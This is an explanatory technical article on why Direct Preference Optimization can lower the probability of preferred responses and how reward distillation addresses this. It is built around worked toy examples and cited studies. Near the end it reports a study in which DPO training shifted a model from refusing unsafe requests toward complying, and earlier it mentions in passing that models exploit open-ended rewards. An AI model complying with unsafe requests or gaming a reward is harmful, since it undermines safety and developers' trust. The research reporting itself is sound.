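# Reward Distillation and Worst-Case Reward Ensembles as Remedies for the Failures of Direct Preference Optimization

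## How does DPO turn human comparisons into a trained model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO aims for the same result with a single run of supervised training on the comparisons. In practice it can fail, sometimes by lowering the probability of the responses people preferred.

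Both methods belong to post-training, the stage after pretraining. A pretrained model has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses to instructions. Good examples take effort to write. Comparisons are easier to produce, since a person who could not write a good summary can often tell which of two summaries is better.

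### Policies and preference pairs

A policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The model builds a response from small units of text called tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is easy to compute for one response, but summing over all responses is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

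The reference policy, π_ref, is the model from which training starts, usually the SFT model. Training updates π and keeps π_ref fixed.

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "winning", l for "losing"). The responses need not come from the model being trained. For example, a pool of language models that included GPT-4 wrote the responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

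Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and their true quality scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.

### From comparisons to rewards

A label shows which response an annotator preferred and is silent on how much better it was. The Bradley-Terry model fills the gap with an assumption. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality, and that the difference between two rewards fixes the chance of each outcome:

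P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference inside it is called the margin. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a large positive margin gives one close to 100%. In the toy case, annotators prefer a to b with probability σ(0.5), about 62%, and b to c with the same probability. They prefer a to c with probability σ(1), about 73%.

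That last figure follows from the other two because under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. This limits the preferences the model can represent. If most annotators preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, no assignment of rewards would reproduce their choices.

RLHF uses the model to estimate rewards from data. It trains a reward model, typically another neural network, to minimise the average over the dataset of

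−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the reward model that makes the observed labels most probable. (All logarithms here are natural.) The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so comparisons cannot reveal their absolute level. For example, rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same label probabilities as rewards of 11, 10.5 and 10. Comparisons therefore determine rewards, at best, up to an additive constant for each prompt, and DPO depends on the freedom to choose that constant.

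### The RLHF objective and the two KL divergences

With a reward function in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces, and the KL term is likewise an average over prompts. The first term favours responses with high reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the positive number β sets its weight. The penalty is there because π_ref already has useful properties that the reward does not measure, such as fluent prose and the knowledge it took from pretraining.

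KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric, so there are two ways to apply it to a policy and its reference:

- reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))
- forward KL: KL(π_ref ‖ π) = Σ π_ref(y) log(π_ref(y) / π(y))

Reverse and forward KL both sum over all responses. Reverse KL, which the RLHF objective uses, weights each response by its probability under the policy, while forward KL uses its probability under the reference model.

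Reverse and forward KL can differ widely. For example, if a prompt has two responses and training moves the policy from the reference probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01), reverse KL is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. Forward KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. If the policy moves further, to (0.9999, 0.0001), reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL rises to 3.91. Reverse KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.693, but forward KL grows without limit as the second response's probability approaches zero.

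So the reverse KL penalty stays finite when the policy drops a response that the reference gives half the time. It becomes large when the policy often gives a response that the reference almost never gives. If we swap the first two distributions, so that the policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the reference is (0.99, 0.01), the two results also swap, giving a reverse KL of 1.61 and a forward KL of 0.64.

### The best policy for a given reward

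The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt the objective can be rewritten as one sum,

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))] = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The quantity π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution. It is positive, but it does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), repairs that and gives

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

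In terms of this distribution, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is called the partition function, a term from statistical physics.

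In the toy case with β = 1, the multipliers are e for a, the square root of e for b, and 1 for c. The partition function is 2.065.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r) | π_opt | log(π_opt / π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.45 | 1 | 1.223 | 0.592 | 0.275 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.359 | −0.225 |
| c | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.048 | −0.725 |

The optimum is a compromise between reward and closeness to the reference policy, with an expected reward of 0.772 and a reverse KL of 0.047, for a total of 0.725. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.675. A policy that always answers a would get the full reward of 1, but a penalty of about 0.80 would reduce its total to 0.20.

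Annotators prefer response b to c, but b's probability falls from 0.45 to 0.359. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 0.725 here, and b's reward is lower than that. The correct solution can therefore reduce the probability of a response that won a comparison.

The same example shows the effect of β. At β = 0.1 the optimum is roughly (0.993, 0.007, 0.00001), so the policy almost always chooses the best response. At β = 10 it is (0.465, 0.442, 0.093), which is close to the reference. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference, and as β shrinks towards zero, the policy's probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward.

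Nobody can compute π_opt directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF instead approximates π_opt through repeated updates. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. This loop needs fresh samples throughout training, and Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that it can be harder to optimise than ordinary supervised learning.

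### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

DPO runs the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The usual derivation of a policy from a reward can be reversed to recover the reward for which a given policy is optimal. This works for any policy that gives some probability to every response the reference can produce. The recovered reward is β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt, and is called the policy's implicit reward.

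The last column of the table gives the implicit rewards of the optimum: 0.275, −0.225 and −0.725. Each is the true reward minus log Z, which is 0.725, so the margins match the true ones, at 0.5 between a and b and 1 between a and c.

That agreement removes the obstacle. The intractable term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Bradley-Terry needs nothing but that difference. Putting the implicit reward into the maximum-likelihood loss for reward models yields the DPO loss for one preference pair:

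L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Training minimises the average loss over the dataset. Each pair requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. The reference values never change. This is a classification problem in which the classifier predicts which response the annotator preferred, and its parameters are those of the language model.

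At the first step the policy equals the reference, every implicit margin is zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, for every pair. If m denotes the implicit margin between the preferred and the rejected response, a gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(−m) × [gradient of log π(y_w | x) − gradient of log π(y_l | x)].

The bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the policy's implicit reward still assigns to the wrong ordering. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little to the gradient.

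Now suppose that a large number of annotators compare a with b, and about 62% choose a while 38% choose b. With the implicit margin at 0.5, the loss is 0.474 on the labels for a and 0.974 on the labels for b, for an average of 0.663. Raising the margin to 2 lowers the loss on the first group to 0.127 but raises it on the second to 2.127, and the average rises to 0.882. The average loss is lowest at the true margin of 0.5, because the labels for b keep the margin from growing further. Comparisons between a and c set the margin between them to 1 in the same way. Since probabilities sum to one, these two margins determine a single policy, which is the RLHF optimum (0.592, 0.359, 0.048).

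β has the same meaning as before, though it now sits inside the sigmoid. To express a margin of 0.5 at β = 1, the policy has to raise the ratio of a to b from 1 to 1.65. At β = 0.1 the same margin requires a ratio of 148. A small β therefore lets a policy travel far from the reference before its implicit rewards become large. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

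### Why DPO spread and where it stands

DPO spread because it needs no reward model or sampling loop, so ordinary supervised training code can minimize its loss. Fisch and colleagues, who later reintroduced an explicit reward model while keeping the supervised training, list Llama 3 and OLMo among the large projects that adopted DPO.

By 2025 DPO had become one of several stages in the open training recipes that use it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) places it between SFT and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks after SFT, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. These figures come from single runs, and each preference pair matched a strong model's response with a weak model's,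 with no human judge. DPO and reinforcement learning differed more clearly in training time than in scores. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours of training, while the final reinforcement learning runs took about five days and used roughly five times as much computing power to generate responses as to learn from them.

Ettinger and colleagues also observe that most recent reasoning models skip preference training. Other developers still use human-style preferences but have returned to reinforcement learning to train on them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that follows SFT with seven reinforcement learning stages and no DPO. The team left preferences until the last stage because a reward for open-ended quality is the easiest for a model to exploit.

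## Why can DPO lower the probability of the responses people preferred?

DPO reached the RLHF optimum in the earlier example because many annotators compared the same two responses and their disagreement kept the margin finite. Real datasets rarely record such disagreement because, as Fisch and colleagues point out, they usually have one label per pair, or at most a few. When a pair has only one label, the preferred response has won every recorded comparison.

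### Margins that grow without limit

The DPO loss for a single label is −log σ(m), where m is the implicit margin. The loss is 0.693 at m = 0, 0.018 at m = 4 and 0.00005 at m = 10. It keeps falling towards zero as m increases but never reaches it, so no finite margin minimises the loss.

If a share p of the labels favours one response, the margin with the lowest loss is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a predictor free to choose any margin for any pair. The best margin is 0.5 when 62% of labels agree, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. When only one annotator compares a with b, agreement is always 100%, so the margin goes towards plus infinity if she picks a, which happens about 62% of the time, and towards minus infinity if she picks b, but never to the true value of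 0.5.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced the problem to the way DPO converts preference probabilities into rewards. Their general objective, as described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), averages an increasing function of the probability that the policy's response beats a competitor, then subtracts the reverse KL penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to using log-odds as that function. Log-odds have no upper bound, and raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, although the first change makes almost no difference to a user.

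Suppose that annotators always prefer y₁ to y₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this certainty requires an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives y₂ a probability of zero for every finite β. The KL penalty cannot prevent this because dropping a response adds only a finite amount to the reverse KL, which cannot outweigh an infinite reward difference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also reports the claim for nearly certain preferences, where the optimum is finite but can lie very far from the reference.

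Fisch and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about finite datasets. Leaving prompts aside, they make two assumptions:

- No response appears in more than one preference pair.
- The policy has a separate parameter for each response.

The total loss is then a sum of terms, one per pair, and the policy can adjust each pair's margin without changing the others. Each term approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity. Every global minimiser of the DPO loss therefore has an infinite margin on every pair, for any β above zero (their Proposition 1). No policy with finite parameters attains this minimum, so the result describes the limit that training approaches.

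Assuming disjoint pairs shortens the proof, but margins can diverge without that assumption. If the labels rank a above b and b above c, the loss still tends to zero as both margins grow. With free parameters, a margin stays finite only if other labels rank the loser above the winner, either directly or through a chain of comparisons.

### A loss that depends only on ratios

The margin can grow without limit even as the preferred response becomes less likely, because it depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, and a ratio can grow while both of its terms shrink. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and training cuts the preferred one to one in a million and the rejected one to one in a trillion, the margin at β = 1 is 13.8 and the DPO loss is 0.000001, close to its lower limit of zero.

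Corollary 1 of Fisch and colleagues keeps the two assumptions above and adds that the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between zero and one. A policy then minimises the loss exactly when it gives zero probability to every rejected response and some positive probability to every preferred one. These positive probabilities can be arbitrarily small, and the remaining probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the dataset.

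Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate this with the toy case used earlier, in which a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset consists of one comparison, in which a beats b. The reference gives a and b the same probability, so the loss simplifies to

log(1 + (π(b) / π(a))^β).

This loss is zero whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is not. The policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) therefore has zero loss, although it gives half its probability to c, the worst response and one that no annotator saw. Its expected reward is 0.5, lower than the untrained reference's 0.675. The policies (1, 0, 0) and (0.01, 0, 0.99) also have zero loss, with expected rewards of 1 and 0.01. Under (0.01, 0, 0.99), the probability of the preferred response has fallen from 0.45 to 0.01.

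DPO controls a property that Wills and colleagues call contextual preference accuracy. This is the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other response's is higher after training than under the reference model. They show that a low DPO loss guarantees high accuracy, but both responses can still lose probability. Even a policy with perfect accuracy can therefore produce the preferred responses less often than it did before training.

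Training may not reach a bad minimum even if one exists. Suppose the policy holds one adjustable score per response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. In Liu and colleagues' example, the margin depends only on the scores of a and b. Each step of gradient descent raises a's score, lowers b's by the same amount and leaves c's unchanged. Starting from the reference, the policy moves towards (1, 0, 0), and the preferred response gains probability at every step.

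An update that widens the margin between the preferred and rejected responses can lower the preferred response's probability only if it also raises the probability of some other response. This can happen because the responses share model parameters. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example in which the policy can express only a restricted set of rewards. Fitting the observed comparison forces a change in the implicit rewards of responses outside the data, and DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data, both preferred and rejected.

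### A worked case with shared tokens

Language models also share parameters across responses, because they build every response from the same tokens. Fisch and colleagues study the simplest version, a bag-of-words model. Each token i has a score θᵢ, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model draws each token independently. A response's probability therefore depends on how often each token occurs, not on the order of the tokens.

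Let a, b and c now stand for tokens instead of whole responses, and let the only preference pair be the preferred string "a b" and the rejected string "a c". Training starts from the reference policy, in which all three scores are zero, so each token has a probability of 1/3 and each two-token string a probability of 1/9.

The token a occurs once in each string, so it cancels out of the margin. The difference in token counts is Δ = (0, 1, −1), and every gradient step moves the scores along Δ. After any number of steps, the scores are τ(0, 1, −1), where τ measures how far training has gone, and the implicit margin is 2βτ.

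| τ | Margin at β = 1 | Loss at β = 1 | "a b" (preferred) | "a c" (rejected) | "b b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.987 |

The probability of the preferred string, "a b", rises at first and then collapses, even though the loss keeps falling. Training raises the score of b, the token that distinguishes the two strings. As b becomes more likely, a becomes rare, which makes "a b" rare too. Nearly all the probability moves to "b b", because each increase in b's score raises its probability at both positions, although no annotator compared "b b" with anything.

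Two propositions generalise the example. Proposition 2 concerns an upper bound on the preferred string's probability, obtained by replacing the softmax's sum over tokens with its largest term. Fisch and colleagues prove that this bound never rises during gradient descent. In the example, the bound is e^(−τ), which equals 1, 0.368, 0.050 and 0.007 at the four points in the table. The true probability starts at 0.111, well below the initial bound of 1, so it can rise at first, and it does until τ is about 0.83. The falling bound eventually forces the probability down, but the probability need not fall at every step.

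The ceiling does not always fall, either. It stays flat if every token in the preferred string has the largest count difference, as when "b b" beats "a c", and DPO then raises the preferred string's probability towards 1. Fisch and colleagues' condition for a strict fall, that the token counts differ in more than one place, does not exclude this case.

Proposition 3 identifies where the probability goes. Take the token whose count differs most in favour of the preferred response, and form a string of the same length that repeats it. The preferred string loses ground to this repetitive one in proportion to τ. The proposition as written refers to a difference in probabilities, but the proof establishes it for log-probabilities:

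log π(preferred) − log π(repetitive) = τk, with k = c·Δ − n max(Δ).

Here c lists the token counts of the preferred string and n is its length. In the example k is 1 − 2 = −1, so at τ = 5, "a b" is e^5 (about 148) times less likely than "b b".

The constant k depends on how similar the two responses are, and in this model the preferred response's probability falls most when they are nearly identical. Suppose the preferred response consists of ten different tokens. If the rejected response differs from it in one token, k is 1 − 10 = −9. If the two have no token in common, k is zero and the preferred response loses no probability to the repetitive string.

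### What β changes

Fisch and colleagues argue that β, the weight on the KL penalty, "can limit the speed at which the optimizer reaches the degenerate solution" but cannot change where the optimizer ends up, so raising it would not fix the problem. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the gradient. For each training pair, β appears only in the factor that scales the step, so it does not affect the step's direction.

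The bag-of-words example shows how large the difference in speed can be. With a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 1, gradient descent takes roughly 2,000 steps to reach τ = 3 and 110,000 to reach τ = 5, because the steps shrink as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, it takes about 700 steps to reach τ = 3 and 1,400 to reach τ = 5. With β = 10, reaching even τ = 1 takes more than 20 million steps, and the preferred string is still above its starting probability at that point.

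With a small β, the loss is also still high when the string "a b" drops below its initial probability, which happens once τ passes 1.87. At β = 1, the loss has by then fallen from 0.693 to 0.023, and a developer watching it would probably have stopped training. At β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, the loss is still 0.52, so training appears to have barely begun.

So in practice, a large β can protect a policy for as long as training lasts. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which compares training algorithms on a small task that takes little compute, found that DPO needed a larger β to remain stable and to overfit less on test problems similar to the training data. On other kinds of problems, DPO with the best β still did no better than the SFT model it started from. A β high enough to keep the policy near the reference also limits what the policy can learn from the comparisons.

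### What happens in trained language models

Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses in real models. Arka Pal and colleagues reported this early on in *Smaug* and proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive. Liu and colleagues saw a substantial decrease in their DPO runs.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as training reduces the preference loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

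Earlier explanations for the drop in the preferred response's probability included long responses, conflicting training examples and limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. The prompts came from a dataset of statements that a model has to agree or disagree with. The researchers gave three models one pass of SFT on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten runs.

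| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Opposite or different answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

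When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a leading space, so even the drop in the preferred token's probability from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B was harmless. The outcome was worse when the two answers meant nearly the same thing. For example, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

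No string in this experiment can repeat a token, so the bag-of-words mechanism cannot be the cause. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the model's last layer. A language model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector and scores each candidate token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step shifts the hidden vector along the difference between the preferred and the rejected token's vectors, which raises the score of every token whose vector points in the same direction.

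Suppose these token vectors differ only in a coordinate for agreement, with values of 2 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Subtracting Never from No gives +1, a move towards agreement. For each unit of that move, the score of Yes rises by 2, while No falls by 1 and Never falls by 2. No becomes more likely relative to Never, as the loss requires, but most of the probability goes to Yes.

For responses with many tokens, the analysis yields a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden vectors across each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Higher scores mean more similar responses. Razin and colleagues report that the CHES score, unlike the other similarity measures they tried, identifies the training examples that contribute most to displacement in UltraFeedback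 and in AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity between the two responses as an important cause, and attributes that similarity to how developers now generate preference data. It found that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses fell on test data as well as on the training set, so the effect is not limited to the pairs the model trained on.

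Preferred responses can still lose probability when the margin is bounded. IPO, proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, gives the margin a finite target, which stops it from growing without limit. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* observes that IPO's loss still depends only on the ratio, and Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they repeated the single-token experiment with IPO.

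### Failure with unlimited data

In the explanations so far, the drop in probability comes from scarce labels, the form of the loss, or the way gradient descent moves shared parameters. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, remove the first and last of these causes by assuming unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and an optimiser that finds the true minimum. DPO can still lower the probability of the preferred response under these assumptions.

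DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit reward can match only some reward functions. If the true reward is not among them, the model is misspecified, and minimizing the DPO loss gives the closest available approximation, where closeness depends on which pairs the annotators compared most often.

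In Gopalan and colleagues' example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts at equal probabilities and has a single parameter θ, which makes the probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The policy can therefore raise the first response's probability only by lowering that of the second, the best one. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets θ to 1/β, because their true rewards differ by 1 and their implicit rewards differ by βθ.

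At β = 1 the policy becomes (0.665, 0.090, 0.245). The best response's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.090, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If annotators had mostly compared the first response with the second, DPO would have reached θ = −0.5 and given the best response a probability of 0.506, for an expected reward of 2.20. The same preferences can therefore raise or lower the best response's probability, depending on which pairs annotators compare. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not have ended below the starting expected reward, because it could always leave the policy unchanged and incur no KL penalty.

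Gopalan and colleagues' AuxDPO adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty keeps the corrections in directions that leave the RLHF solution unchanged near the reference policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions across academic subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 32.6% after DPO-Positive and 39.3% after AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%. These results fit the theory, but benchmark accuracy does not measure whether the preferred training responses lost probability, and a gain could have other causes.

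Wills and colleagues analyse a different mismatch, in which no reward function fits the preferences, as with the cyclic preferences mentioned earlier. A larger model cannot remove the error this causes in DPO, whereas a more flexible policy would fix the failure in Gopalan and colleagues' example.

### How serious is the fall?

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) argue that several of the theoretical arguments rely on unrealistic settings. They object that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument needs unbounded rewards, and that the example in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* needs training to change parameters for which it has no samples, which gradient-based training would not do. The same doubt applies to Corollary 1. When every response in the three-response example had its own free parameter, gradient descent moved towards the good optimum, although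 the bad optima remained possible in theory.

Their own results show that DPO can fail without these features. They consider three responses with true rewards between 0 and 1 and a softmax policy whose scores must also lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can grow without bound. In one construction, the reference is already the best policy available, but the dataset contains few comparisons involving the best response. That response may lose them by chance, since under Bradley-Terry a response that is better by a full point still loses 27% of the time. DPO then lowers its probability. For any β and any dataset of at least three comparisons, the policy has at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.1 in expected reward. The label itself is wrong here, because most people would have preferred the response whose probability falls, but the annotator did not.

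Early stopping offers partial protection. Developers do not train to convergence, and in the bag-of-words example a run that ended at τ = 1 would have raised the preferred string's probability from 0.111 to 0.163. But a real dataset mixes pairs that differ in a few words with pairs that differ completely, and training stops at the same point for all of them. Fisch and colleagues note that stopping soon enough to protect the similar pairs leaves the policy undertrained on the distinct ones.

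Some decreases are also legitimate, like the decrease in b's probability in the exact RLHF optimum computed earlier. SFT on the preferred responses can push their probability close to one before DPO begins, leaving little room for it to rise. SFT cannot be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues obtained similar results from base models without SFT.

Whether a fall in the probability of preferred responses does harm depends on which responses gain. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. But its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the training pairs with the highest CHES scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

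## How does reward distillation work, and which failures does it remove?

DPO's margins can grow without limit because a label records which response won but not by how much. In reward distillation, the first of the two remedies that Fisch and colleagues propose, a separate reward model scores both responses, and the policy learns to match its margin to the difference between the scores. The name comes from knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another.

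For a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a reward model r, the loss is

L = ( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − m )²,

where m is the same implicit margin as in DPO:

m = β log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)].

Training minimises the average of L over many pairs. The partition function cancels, as it does in DPO, because only differences enter the loss.

Suppose the reward model gives a and b their true rewards of 1 and 0.5, and β = 1. Before training, the implicit margin is zero and the distillation loss is 0.25. The loss falls to zero at a margin of 0.5, then rises to 2.25 at a margin of 2. With one label in favour of a, the DPO loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and keeps falling as the margin grows.

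The gradients differ in the same way. If Δr denotes the reward model's margin, a step of distillation moves the parameters in the direction

2β(Δr − m) × [gradient of log π(y₁ | x) − gradient of log π(y₂ | x)].

DPO multiplies the same bracket by βσ(−m), which is always positive, so every step on a pair widens its margin m. Distillation's factor turns negative once m exceeds Δr, so further steps narrow the margin.

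Swapping y₁ and y₂ reverses the sign of both margins and leaves their squared difference unchanged. The loss therefore does not depend on which response an annotator preferred, so the policy can train on pairs that nobody has labelled.

### The procedure and its cost

Distillation takes three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, as in RLHF.
2. Run the reward model once over all the responses that the policy will train on, and store the scores.
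3. Train the policy on the stored score differences with the squared loss, starting from the reference policy.

A developer can reuse the original preference pairs in the last two steps, or add other pairs of responses.

Reward distillation requires training one more model than DPO and running one pass of scoring. Fisch and colleagues trained their reward models for 3,000 steps on 16 chips and their policies for 10,000 steps on 32 chips, at about the same number of steps per second. The reward model therefore added roughly 15% to the computing time, before scoring. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical study of training objectives, notes that the added computation is usually small because a small network on top of a frozen language model tends to suffice. Once the scores are saved, policy training runs almost exactly like DPO and no longer needs the reward model in memory.

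Online reinforcement learning needs much more memory and computation than reward distillation. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *REBEL* that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic that predicts rewards. PPO also needs new responses throughout training, which a language model generates one token at a time. Scoring a finished response is much faster, and the reward model can score many responses in parallel.

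### Why the minimiser is the RLHF optimum

Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues connects this regression to the RLHF objective. Under the following premises, a policy that minimises the distillation loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the same reward r and the same β > 0:

- Reference support: the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.
- Data support: for every prompt, every pair of responses has a positive probability of appearing among the scored pairs.
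- Unrestricted policy: the minimum is taken over all probability distributions, including those that no real network can represent.
- Fixed, finite reward: r gives each prompt and response one finite number.

The proof first shows that the RLHF optimum π_opt has zero loss. The reference policy gives every response positive probability and the rewards are finite, so π_opt's probabilities are all positive and their logarithms are defined. As shown earlier, the implicit margins of π_opt equal the reward margins, so the loss is zero on every pair. Because the policy is unrestricted, it can equal π_opt, so the minimum loss is zero.

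It remains to rule out any other minimiser. Let π be a policy whose average loss is zero. An average of squares is zero only if the square is zero for every pair that has positive probability, and data support extends this to all pairs. Hence, for any two responses,

log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x) = log π_opt(y₁ | x) − log π_opt(y₂ | x).

After rearranging, log π − log π_opt has the same value for every response to a given prompt, so π equals π_opt times a constant k. Both distributions sum to one, so k = 1.

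This argument holds under a weaker condition than data support, because the constant k is the same for any two responses linked by a chain of scored pairs. In the toy case, scores for (a, b) and (b, c) would determine the whole policy. But the chain has to reach every possible response, and no dataset comes close to covering all 10^470 of them.

### Which reward models qualify

Because distillation learns from scores, the proof never converts a reward into a probability of winning. DPO needs the Bradley-Terry model for that conversion because it learns from labels. The reward in distillation can therefore be any function with finite values, such as an average of star ratings or the output of a ranking model trained with a different loss.

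Unlike other scoring functions, Bradley-Terry fixes the scale of the reward, since a margin of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning. The RLHF optimum depends on the reward r and β only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a developer who changes the scoring function has to tune β again.

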